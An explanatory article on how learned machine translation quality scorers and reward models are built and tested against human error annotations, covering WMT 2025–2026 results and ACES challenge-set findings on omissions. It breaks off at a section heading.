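# How well learned quality scorers track human error categories, and where they fail

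## What a learned scorer computes and what human annotators mark

A learned scorer is a model that takes a text and predicts, as a number, how good people would judge it to be. Developers use these scores to compare systems, filter out bad outputs and train other models. A scorer used for training is called a reward model. Machine translation researchers have long checked such scores against human judgments. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has collected human judgments of competing systems since 2006, and in recent years professional translators have also marked individual errors in the output and sorted them into categories such as missing content or mistranslated words. Since a score is a single number and an annotation is a list of errors, the two can agree well on average even if the score barely changes in response to one kind of error.

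### From three texts to one number

Suppose a German timetable notice reads "Der Zug nach Lyon fährt um 14:30 Uhr von Gleis 7 ab, außer sonntags." The reference, a trusted human translation, is "The train to Lyon leaves from platform 7 at 14:30, except on Sundays." A translation system produces the candidate "The train to Lyon leaves from platform 9 at 14:30." The candidate gives the wrong platform and omits the Sunday exception.

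*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presents a widely used scorer that takes all three texts. A multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The encoder was pretrained to fill in hidden tokens in text from about a hundred languages, so texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even across languages. COMET then averages the token vectors of each text to get one vector for the source (s), one for the candidate (h) and one for the reference (r).

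The next step compares them. COMET multiplies the candidate's vector, element by element, with each of the other two, takes the absolute differences as well, and strings the results together:

x = (h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|)

The regression layer, a small feed-forward network, turns x into a single number ŷ. Each training example has a human score y, and training adjusts the network and the encoder to reduce the squared error (y − ŷ)². The output is therefore on the same scale as the human scores.

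The source's own vector is not part of x, though x still includes comparisons with the source. Rei and colleagues tried adding the vector, but performance improved in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and only trivially, so they left it out on the intuition that the reference contains the most important information.

Often no reference exists, for instance when a translation service checks an output it has just produced. Scoring from the source and candidate alone is called quality estimation, and CometKiwi is a common scorer for it.

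### Other designs

Some measures still in use are not trained on human scores. BLEU computes the share of the candidate's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, and applies a penalty if the candidate is too short; chrF compares sequences of characters instead. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) includes both as baselines. On the train sentence, ignoring punctuation, nine of the candidate's ten words match the reference, and the missing Sunday clause lowers BLEU only through the length penalty. If the candidate had the correct platform, 7, but used "departs" for "leaves", nine of its ten words would still match, and the harmless synonym would break more of the four-word sequences than the wrong platform did.

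Embedding similarity relaxes the need for exact word matches. BERTScore pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference by the cosine similarity of their vectors, then reports precision, recall and a combined score. It treats "departs" and "leaves" as near matches, but it may do the same with "7" and "9", which appear in similar contexts. YiSi-1 belongs to the same family. Both metrics use a pretrained encoder, but neither is fitted to human judgments.

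Newer metrics keep COMET's fine-tuned regression design but use much larger models. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built MetricX-25 by adding a regression layer to Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. MetricX-25 reads its three texts as one input, whereas COMET encodes them separately, so the network can relate individual words across texts before any averaging. The input also includes the two languages, with the national variety where that matters, and the human scale on which to predict. Juraska and colleagues added synthetic bad translations to the training data, including over- and undertranslations and fluent but unrelated text, because ordinary WMT data contains too few of them.

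Span tagging gives the scorer a second job. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, kept a regression layer and added another layer that labels every token of the candidate as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. A formula converts the labelled spans into a score:

e = minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical, score = (25 − e) / 25, with a floor of 0

One major error gives a span-based score of 0.8, but this score makes up only two ninths of xCOMET's final number. The other seven ninths come from the regression layer, run once with the source, once with the reference and once with both. The labels record severity but not category, and they attach only to tokens of the candidate, so a missing clause has no token of its own to label. According to Lavie and colleagues, taggers also remain much worse than humans at finding errors.

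The last design is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model with a prompt. GEMBA prompts a GPT model for a quality score. Its successor, GEMBA-MQM, and the similar AutoMQM prompt for a list of errors with severities, and a fixed formula then computes the score from that list. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) includes a typical prompt, which gives the model the role of a professional translator and requests up to five errors, each with a type, the marked text, a severity and an explanation. With that prompt, GPT-4o listed 3.29 errors per segment (the sentence or paragraph being evaluated), while human annotators had marked 1.59. However, it identified omissions only after Wang and colleagues added an example of one to the prompt.

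Prompted language models are now the best-performing judges, at least when the underlying model is strong. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results from the 2026 round of WMT in which prompted Gemini and GPT models agreed with human scores better than chrF, COMET-22 or xCOMET did. An entry built on the older Llama 3.3 ranked below chrF.

### Reward models for chat

Chat answers seldom have a reference, and people seldom grade them on an absolute scale. Outside translation the dominant method is comparison, as Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, point out: a person sees two answers and picks one. A reward model for chat is typically a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The usual way to train it borrows a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and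 Milton Terry. It sets the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one comparison is then

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers get equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by 2.

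A reward model is very similar in structure to a quality-estimation scorer, with a pretrained network that outputs one number and uses no reference, but its training labels are choices between two answers. Only the gap between two scores enters the loss, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the loss, and a single reward doesn't mean "good" or "broken" the way a score on an annotator's scale does. These choices also give very little information about errors. If one answer contains an invented date and the other skips half the question, the label records only which fault bothered the annotator more.

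The two families overlap. Rei and colleagues trained one version of COMET on pairs of translations. Its loss pulls the better translation closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, and drops to zero once the gap reaches a set margin. *LocQE* (2026), on scoring translations of localised content, uses human scores directly and also trains on preference pairs derived from those scores, wherever two translations of the same segment differ by more than a standard deviation. A translation scorer can also serve as a reward model, a use that Guerreiro and colleagues list alongside system comparison.

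### What annotators mark

In direct assessment, the simplest human protocol, an annotator scores a translation from 0 to 100. This needs no special training, so WMT could gather scores for nearly 50 language pairs, mostly from non-experts. Because some annotators are harsher than others, researchers usually standardise each person's scores before using them. COMET-22, the version that WMT runs as a baseline, learned from such scores. But they can disagree sharply with expert judgement. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate output from WMT 2020 in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. The original WMT scores correlated only weakly with the experts' system ranking for English to German, and negatively for Chinese to English.

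The experts used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. Freitag and colleagues adapted the scheme for general translation, and WMT began using it. The table shows their categories and how often each occurred in their data, which included both human and machine translations.

| Category | What it covers | Share of errors, English→German | Share of errors, Chinese→English |
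|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: omission | Source content missing from the translation | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Accuracy: addition | Information that the source does not contain | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy: mistranslation | Source content rendered inaccurately | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| Accuracy: untranslated text | Source text left as it was | 3.1% | – |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters | 34.2% | 29.8% |
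| Terminology | Unsuitable or inconsistent terms | 8.6% | 5.4% |
| Style | Awkward wording | 14.6% | 5.7% |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for names, dates, times, currencies, addresses or telephone numbers | – | 7.1% |
| Non-translation | A whole segment too garbled to analyse, or unrelated to the source | 0.2% | 0.0% |

(A dash means that the published breakdown has no separate figure; a small "other" category also exists.)

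Several errors that matter a great deal to users have no category of their own. A wrong number counts as a mistranslation, since the locale categories cover only format. Output in the wrong language has no fixed category and might be marked as untranslated text, mistranslation or non-translation. "Hallucination" isn't an MQM term, so a single invented detail would count as an addition, and a fluent text about something else entirely as a non-translation. Annotators mark omitted words in the source, because there is nothing in the translation to highlight.

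Severity depends on the effect on the reader. A major error may confuse or mislead, or it sits in a prominent place. A minor one is noticeable but loses no meaning, and a neutral mark records mere preference. The weights are as follows:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over annotators, and ranges from 0 (no errors) to 25. WMT often prints it with a minus sign. The general MQM standard recommended a weight of 10 for major errors, but Freitag and colleagues chose 5 after trying a range of values because it best balanced stable system rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The weight is not an estimate of how much harm a major error does. Severity also varies a lot within a category. Annotators called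 13% of omissions major in the German data and 61% in the English data.

### The train sentence under MQM

An annotator working on the train sentence would highlight "außer sonntags" in the source as an omission and "9" in the candidate as a mistranslation. Both errors are major because either could leave a traveller stranded, so the score is 5 + 5 = 10.

A single annotator's score of 10 shows how many errors counted and how severe they were, but not their categories. The scheme allows at most five errors per segment, so the annotator can only reach exactly 10 by marking two major errors and nothing else that counts. Including subcategories, twenty kinds of error add 5 points when major, which makes 210 possible pairs. A candidate with the right platform and the Sunday clause intact, but with the train going to Lille at 15:30, would also get a 10. Averaging over three annotators hides even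 the number of errors, because scores of 5, 10 and 15 average to 10 and so do 0, 5 and 25. When developers train a regression scorer on MQM data, they use only this number as the label, without the highlighted words or their categories.

### Annotation without categories

MQM is slow and needs trained experts, and by one estimate a segment can cost up to ten times as much as under direct assessment. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper protocol, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators mark error spans as minor or major without naming a category, use a special tag for omissions, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100 while looking at their own marks. Among the published examples, a translation that dropped a speaker label scored 86, and one that turned collards into cabbages and chard into lard scored 17. On English to German, ESA ordered 94.9% of system pairs the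 same way as WMT's official MQM annotation, the same percentage as a new round of MQM.

WMT has since moved most of its evaluation to ESA, using it for 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025. WMT26 takes its gold standard from contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of a document side by side. Zouhar and colleagues found that showing three at once cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and improved agreement between annotators. However, the newest human labels have no MQM categories, so studying how scorers handle wrong numbers requires using older MQM data, classifying the ESA spans afterwards, or constructing test cases with a known error.

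Annotators seem to care about accuracy. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) criticises both MQM and ESA for focusing heavily on accuracy at the expense of other qualities, and Freitag and colleagues got almost the same system ranking from accuracy errors alone as from all errors. So if a scorer overlooks a wrong platform number, it is unlikely to be because the annotators who produced the human labels were generally indifferent to accuracy.

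Missed errors are a more serious problem. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators review their own finished work. The annotators kept more than 80% of their earlier marks unchanged, but they also marked new errors equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Differences between teams can be far larger. On the translations that Kocmi and colleagues compared, WMT's official annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while a second team of experienced MQM annotators marked 0.53. So a scorer may be right to penalise something that no annotator marked.

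## How agreement is measured, overall and by error type

The human labels are imperfect, but WMT uses them as its standard and tests each scorer against them in two ways. The system-level test checks whether the scorer's averages over a test set rank whole translation systems as the annotators do. The segment-level test checks whether its scores agree with the annotators' on single segments, where its mistakes can't cancel out as they can in an average. Developers need system-level agreement to choose the better of two systems, and segment-level agreement to filter individual outputs or train a model on the scores.

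### Ranking systems

From 2021 to 2023, WMT used pairwise accuracy for systems, which is the share of system pairs that the scorer puts in the same order as the annotators. It penalizes every disagreement equally, whether the difference between the two systems is obvious or so small that the annotators' order is close to random.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Brian Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares degrees of certainty instead. For each pair of systems, a permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual segments, many times over, and counts how often the shuffled data give the first system a lead at least as large as its real one. The resulting p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and near 0.5 if the data don't separate them. The test runs once on the human scores and once on the scorer's, and

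SPA = the average, over all pairs of systems, of 1 − |p(human) − p(scorer)|

Here is an invented case with three systems.

| Pair | p, annotators | p, scorer | Soft credit | Plain credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1 |
| A against C | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1 |
| B against C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The scorer ranks B and C in the wrong order, but it loses only 0.10 because the annotators had no firm preference between them. It loses more on A and C, which it ranks correctly but separates far less clearly than the annotators do. If its scores had placed C above B with near certainty, at a p-value of 0.98, that pair would have scored 0.47 and the average would have dropped to 0.70.

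### Ranking translations of one sentence

Ties make segment-level agreement hard to measure. Annotators often give two translations the same score, for instance because neither contains an error. A regression scorer almost never does, because it outputs numbers with many decimals, so a strict comparison would count it as wrong on nearly every pair that the annotators tied.

In 2023, Daniel Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie calibration as a remedy. It treats two translations as tied if the scorer's numbers differ by no more than a threshold, and it chooses the threshold that maximizes each scorer's accuracy. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the scorer and annotators agree, either on which translation is better or that the two are tied. The following example uses four translations of the train sentence, again with invented scores.

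| Translation | Annotators' MQM score (0 is best) | Scorer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with "leaves" | 0 | 0.91 |
| Correct, with "departs" | 0 | 0.89 |
| Platform 9 instead of 7 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Platform 9, and no Sunday exception | 10 | 0.86 |

Four translations make six pairs. Without a threshold, the scorer gets four pairs right. It wrongly separates the two correct versions, which the annotators tied, and wrongly ranks the translation with two errors above the one with a single error. A threshold of 0.02 ties the two correct versions, which raises accuracy to five out of six, or 0.83. It also ties the two faulty versions, which is still wrong. A threshold of 0.03 would tie the "departs" version with the worst translation and lower accuracy to 0.67, so the scorer's official result would be 0.83.

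Calibration can create ties but can't break them, so a judge that gives 85 out of 100 to most translations gets no credit for any pair of those translations that the annotators scored differently.

WMT compares only translations of the same source, so a scorer gains nothing by recognising which sentences are hard to translate. As a check, the 2025 round included sentinel-src, a model that predicts quality from the source sentence alone. It gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so it is right only when the annotators also tied. Lavie and colleagues report an average segment accuracy of 0.193 for it, so annotators presumably tied about a fifth of the pairs. A scorer that never ties and ranks translations at random would get half of the remaining four fifths right. Its accuracy would be roughly 0.40, which is a more useful baseline than 0 for reading the segment results.

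### The 2025 results

The 2025 averages below cover the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

| Scorer | Type | Systems (SPA) | Segments (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge (OpenAI o3), with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
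| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Fine-tuned language model | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Fine-tuned encoder, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

GPT-4.1, with a simple prompt and no examples, was best at ranking systems. The top three metrics at the segment level were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which was trained on human scores. Lavie and colleagues called the segment-level result surprising because trained scorers had led in previous years.

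Access to a reference explains part of the gap between segment-level and system-level results. All three segment-level leaders had one, and the plain LLM judges did not. Adding a reference raised TASER's segment accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549 but its system-level result only from 0.833 to 0.846. Ties may explain another part. Claude 4 scored below the coin-flip level of 0.40 on segments but ranked systems better than almost any other entry. DeepSeek V3 showed the same pattern to a lesser degree (0.368 and 0.797). A judge whose orderings were really worse than chance would be unlikely to rank systems that well, but one that gives the same few round scores could, because small differences add up over a test set even if most pairs tie. Lavie and colleagues don't test this explanation and say that the result needs further analysis.

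Replacing soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) with plain pairwise accuracy for systems left GPT-4.1 at 0.849 and moved YiSi-1 only from 0.791 to 0.795, so SPA does not explain the strong showing of the older measures. The test data is one proposed explanation. WMT had picked difficult source texts, in long paragraph-like segments and in more varied languages than before, which left fewer segments per language pair. Translation systems tuned on automatic scores also affected the results, and leaving them out raised COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.770.

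An accuracy of 0.55 is close to the rate at which single annotators agree with a gold standard. In a test reported in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team), ten annotators working between Chinese and English matched the expert-revised preference on an average of 54.7% of pairs.

### The 2026 results

In the most recent round, which WMT presented in October 2026, LLM judges led at the segment level as well as the system level. The test had also changed considerably. WMT (2026) covered 21 language pairs and prioritized eight, including English to Northern Sámi and Czech to Vietnamese. The human scores came from contrastive ESA. The references were no longer translated from scratch. WMT (2026) describes them as machine output that people had post-edited or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed.

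The segment measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), was also new. For each pair of translations that an annotator saw side by side, it computes the gap between the human scores and the gap between the scorer's scores, then correlates the two sets of gaps. Ties need no special treatment, and large gaps count for more than small ones. A few outliers can dominate a linear correlation, however, as Lavie and colleagues had noted the year before.

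*Hy-MT3* reproduces these official results for the eight priority pairs.

| Scorer | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10 (an ensemble) | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
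| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The LLM judges now lead by more on segments than on systems, where chrF is within 0.04 of the top score. BERTScore was third on segments in 2025 but is second from last in this list. *Hy-MT3* doesn't include a row for YiSi-1, the 2025 leader.

A large part of the difference between the two years comes from changes in the test. COMET-22 is the same model in both years and chrF the same formula, yet their system-level results rose from 0.709 to 0.862 and from 0.789 to 0.890, respectively. The newer LLM judges may well be better at scoring single segments, but the measure, the annotation method, the references and the languages all changed along with the models.

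The Tencent team also tested its own judge, TransRubric, on the same data. TransRubric uses Gemini 3.6 Flash to check a translation against a list of criteria before scoring it. It reached 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, so the criteria added little to what the same model achieved as an official entry. Model size may matter less than this list of leaders suggests. The organisers' findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a guide to the conference programme.

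Nobody can split these figures by error type because ESA leaves out error categories. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found the category field empty on all 561,481 error spans in the WMT26 data.

### How an average hides a blind spot

Suppose that the correct order depends on an omission in 4% of pairs, close to the share of omissions among the errors in Freitag and colleagues' German data, and that a scorer orders 75% of the other pairs correctly. If it guesses on the omission pairs, its overall accuracy is 0.96 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it gets them all wrong, its overall accuracy is still 0.72, only three points below its accuracy on the other pairs. A reader can't tell from the overall figure that omissions caused the drop.

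WMT25 contains a real and more extreme case. Besides sentinel-src, the organisers ran sentinel-cand, which scores the candidate translation without seeing the source or a reference, so it cannot detect a wrong platform number or a missing clause. Its segment accuracy was 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1 and about six points below YiSi-1. Presumably it detects awkward or broken text, which often occurs alongside other errors. A model that cannot check meaning can therefore achieve most of the best scorers' advantage over coin flips.

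The system-level test did expose this blind spot, at 0.572. It could miss a narrower one, because a system ranking depends only on how systems differ. If every system in the test drops a clause in about 2% of sentences, ignoring dropped clauses doesn't lower a scorer's result. The failure appears once someone builds a system that drops more clauses, and the scorer may already be in use by then.

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like such a case. It compared six translation systems by having DeepSeek-R1 choose between pairs of translations on one criterion at a time: faithfulness, fluency or consistency of style. ALMA-13B-R, an open translation model, ranked at the top under CometKiwi but second from last on faithfulness. The faithfulness ranking came from a language model, so it is weaker evidence than a human count of errors. Still, it shows that two automatic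 evaluations of the same outputs can disagree about a system when one of them assesses only meaning.

### Testing one error at a time

Human annotations contain few examples of rare errors, so planting an error is a faster way to find out whether a scorer misses it. A contrastive pair has two candidate translations of the same source, one with a known error, and a scorer passes if it scores the other higher. For the train sentence, one candidate might keep "except on Sundays" and the other might drop it.

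ACES, the broadest collection of this kind, has 36,476 pairs of translations across 146 language pairs and covers 68 types of error, or phenomena. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* that they started from the accuracy branch of MQM because machine translations have become fluent and accuracy errors can be dangerous in medical or legal texts. They added output in the wrong language and translations that contradict real-world knowledge, two classes that MQM lacks. Each item also includes a reference for scorers that need one.

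Moghe and colleagues adapted most of the pairs from existing datasets. For omissions and additions, they took sentences from FLORES-101, a multilingual translation benchmark, and used a method that finds removable phrases from the probabilities a translation model assigns to words. They applied it to 46 languages paired with English and to ten other language pairs. Other items come from datasets built to test paraphrase recognition, ambiguous words, pronouns or gender. In many pairs, even the better translation has flaws. This is deliberate, because in practice scorers rarely compare a perfect translation with one that has a single error.

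A planted error may not resemble the errors that systems actually make, and a pass rate doesn't measure how often an error occurs. Automatic construction can also fail to make the incorrect candidate worse. Moghe and colleagues took measures to prevent this, but they acknowledge that people verified every item in DEMETR, a smaller alternative. DEMETR has 31,000 examples translated into English from ten languages, with 35 kinds of planted error. Its results are similar in that performance varies considerably between categories, and often no scorer is clearly best.

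### Results by category

ACES reports a version of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. A pair of translations is concordant if the scorer rates the good one higher and discordant otherwise, including ties.

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

The result, τ, runs from −1 to 1, and a scorer that guesses without ties gets 0. The share of pairs ranked correctly is (1 + τ) / 2. For example, the average τ for omissions in 2022 was 0.713, so scorers ranked about 86% of omission pairs correctly on average (1.713 / 2 ≈ 0.857).

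The table gives the average over the scorers of the 2022 round, with the train sentence as illustration where it fits.

| Category | The error in the worse candidate | Average τ, 2022 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not translate | Translates something that should stay as it is | 0.735 | 86.8% |
| Omission | Leaves out source content, such as the Sunday exception | 0.713 | 85.7% |
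| Punctuation | Has wrong or missing punctuation | 0.578 | 78.9% |
| Untranslated | Leaves source words standing, such as "Gleis" | 0.404 | 70.2% |
| Mistranslation | Renders content wrongly, such as platform 9 for platform 7 | 0.389 | 69.5% |
| Overtranslation | Is more specific than the source, such as "express train" | 0.312 | 65.6% |
| Addition | Contains content that the source lacks | 0.290 | 64.5% |
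| Real-world knowledge | Has an error that takes knowledge of the world to notice | 0.282 | 64.1% |
| Undertranslation | Is less specific than the source, such as "vehicle" for "train" | 0.167 | 58.4% |
| Wrong language | Is a translation into a language nobody asked for | 0.075 | 53.8% |

A plain average of the ten categories is 0.39, or 70% of pairs. That happens to be almost exactly the result for mistranslation, and it would give no hint that the same scorers had handled the wrong language little better than by chance. (ACES has a weighted total of its own, the ACES-Score, which is handy for ranking scorers and hides just as much.)

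Scorers' accuracy doesn't follow how serious the errors are. On average, scorers did better on punctuation than on invented content or text in the wrong language, although a reader can usually repair a missing comma but can't use a text in a language they don't read. They also did much better on omissions than on additions, with 86% of pairs correct against 65%, even though both errors involve a phrase that is in one text and absent from the other.

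Each row averages over very different errors. Mistranslation includes wrong numbers and names, wrong dates and units, ambiguous words, pronouns, swapped word order and nonsense words, so 0.389 is weak evidence of how well scorers handle platform numbers. Each row also averages over scorers of different designs. A τ of 0.075 could mean that all of them performed near chance, or that half were at 0.70 and the other half at −0.55, consistently scoring text in the wrong language higher. Only in the second case would someone choosing a scorer have a good one available.

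Moghe and colleagues repeated the test on the scorers submitted in 2023, which brought the total to 50. There was still no scorer that did best on every phenomenon, and different families of scorers were weak on different ones. Developers often cite agreement with human scores as evidence that a new scorer is better in general, but these results give that inference little support. Among other things, Moghe and colleagues recommend combining scorers with different strengths.

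They also tried language models from three families as judges. These did worse than the string-overlap measures, and without a reference their τ was negative in every category. The negative values may come from ties, which τ counts as errors, rather than from a systematic preference for the worse translation. For example, a judge that gives both candidates the same score in 60% of pairs, orders 35% correctly and reverses 5% has a τ of (35 − 65) / 100 = −0.30, even though it is right in seven out of eight pairs where it scores the two differently. A tie is still a failure for a filter or a reward model, because the error goes unpenalized. A finer scoring scale might fix ties, but it would not correct a real preference for the worse translation.

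### How far the score drops

ACES records only which candidate scored higher, not by how much. Suppose one scorer gives the complete train sentence 0.870 and the version without the Sunday exception 0.868, and shows the same 0.002 drop on every omission pair. Its τ is 1. A second scorer lowers the score for an omission by 0.30 in nine pairs out of ten and wrongly raises it by 0.05 in the tenth. Its τ is only 0.8, although its average drop is 0.265, more than a hundred times the first scorer's.

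Moghe and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity separately, reasoning that an ideal scorer should give good translations relatively high scores and incorrect ones low scores. Raw drops in score can't be compared between scorers, because a one-point drop is small on a scale from 0 to 100 but covers the full range of a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing them requires a common measure, such as the size of each drop relative to the spread of that scorer's own outputs.

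Which of the two figures matters depends on the use. The first scorer is better for picking the better of two otherwise identical translations, because it never fails at this. But with that scorer, a service that publishes everything above 0.80 would let the incomplete sentence through every time. The scorer can also choose wrongly between translations that differ in several ways at once, because a penalty of 0.002 for a missing clause is outweighed if the incomplete version has slightly more natural phrasing, for which the scorer may add 0.01. High τ with low sensitivity therefore means that a scorer detects an error in controlled tests but penalizes it too little to affect decisions in practice. A large average drop with a mediocre τ suggests that a scorer heavily penalizes some instances of an error but doesn't penalize others, or even rewards them.

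### Newer tests

The scorers in the ACES table are four years old, and the language models in the follow-up date from about 2023 or earlier. Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol might not produce the same ten numbers. More recent tests exist, but they cover fewer categories.

At WMT25, several teams submitted challenge sets, which are collections of difficult cases like ACES. Lavie and colleagues conclude from the results that scorers still have major weaknesses, including being susceptible to fluent text unrelated to the source and giving unstable scores to very poor or unusual outputs. One of the sets, by Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), contains empty strings and text in the wrong language or a mix of languages, mainly for Japanese-to-Chinese translation. Wrong-language output was the weakest category in 2022, and researchers still considered it worth testing three years later. The programme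 that Machine Translate lists for 2026 includes a preregistered audit by Maksim Silchenko of the asymmetry between omissions and additions, and a challenge set by Lisa Vasileva on refusals, surplus text and hallucination.

Another approach splits human judgments by broad criterion. For FiRE, Gao and colleagues collected 1,600 pairs of translations from English to Chinese and 1,600 from Russian to Chinese. Three annotators per direction said which translation was better on faithfulness, fluency, style and overall, with ties allowed. Agreement was good for a task with three possible answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 and 0.81 for faithfulness, and 0.57 and 0.62 for style. Language models that compared two translations directly on one criterion agreed with these labels better than LLM judges that listed the errors in each translation and added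 them up. However, the error-listing judges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini by default, so weaker models may account for part of the gap. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) similarly measures how often LLM judges pick the better translation, separately for accuracy and fluency.

These criteria are still coarse. Faithfulness in FiRE combines omissions, distortions and invented content, which ranged from very easy to fairly hard on ACES. Error lists from LLM judges would in principle be more specific, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best entries at WMT25 marked the right characters with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 9–13%, against 47% for human annotators.

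Developers already use such lists to report progress by error type. The Tencent team states that, on 5,000 real-world samples, its new translation model reduced the share of outputs with omissions or additions by 74% and the share with mistranslations by 43% compared with its predecessor. Those shares come from TransRubric's error annotations, but the team describes validating only TransRubric's overall score, on WMT26 data and against its ten annotators. A judge can do well on the overall score and still miss many of the omissions in both models' outputs.

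## Omissions

Most scorers that output a single number rank a complete translation above one with a phrase missing. In the 2023 round of ACES tests, COMET-22 got 91% of the omission pairs right, and CometKiwi got 96% without using a reference translation. Scorers that mark errors in the output often fail on the same pairs, because a missing phrase, such as an exception for Sundays, leaves no word in the output to mark.

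### When marked errors decide the winner

Moghe and colleagues measured this with SPAN-ACES, a version of ACES that also records where the error is in each incorrect translation. The test uses only the errors a scorer marks, not its numeric score. A scorer passes if it marks fewer errors in the good translation than in the incorrect one, so a tie is a failure. For scorers that also predict severity, a second version weights each error with xCOMET's severity weights and compares the totals.

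COMET-22 doesn't mark errors, so Moghe and colleagues derived error spans from its internal vectors. For each token of the translation, they took the highest cosine similarity to any token of the source or reference, then marked tokens using a fixed threshold. The table shows τ on the omission pairs, with the share of pairs ranked correctly in brackets.

| Scorer | Using its own score | Using the number of marked errors | Using severity weights |
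|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.822 (91%) | −0.770 (12%) | – |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.542 (77%) | −0.381 (31%) | −0.197 (40%) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.281 (64%) | 0.165 (58%) | 0.385 (69%) |

A flawless tagger that can mark only words in the output would get a τ of −1 on omissions if both translations were perfect apart from the missing phrase, because it would mark nothing in either one and tie on every pair. The negative values therefore don't mean that these scorers prefer incomplete translations. Real taggers are also biased against the complete translation, because it has more words that they could wrongly mark. The same bias helps on additions, where the incorrect translation is longer, and there the spans from COMET-22 reached 0.598.

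Only GEMBA-MQM has a positive result among the three. A language model that lists errors can include an omission without pointing to a word in the output. GEMBA-MQM's own score already comes from such a list, so switching to marked errors doesn't explain the rise from 0.281 to 0.385. Moghe and colleagues attribute the rise to either a change in the GPT-4 model between the two runs or the different weights.

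xCOMET-XL does better with its own score, to which the marked errors contribute only a small part. Moghe and colleagues recommend that developers move from single scores to labelled error spans, because a bare number tells a user so little. For omissions, that would be a step backwards unless the format has a place for missing content.

Scorers that output a single number can also fail on omissions. When Moghe and colleagues prompted a GPT model for a score from 0 to 100, it used only seven different values across all of ACES. Its τ on omissions was −0.281 with a reference and −0.568 without one, presumably because of ties.

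The scorers rank differently by size of penalty. Moghe and colleagues divided each scorer's average drop by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of its WMT scores. An omission lowered the score by 0.32 of that range under COMET-22, 0.62 under CometKiwi and 1.13 under GEMBA-MQM. GEMBA-MQM fails on many more omission pairs than COMET-22, but its average penalty on this scale is more than three times as large.

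### How ACES builds its omission pairs

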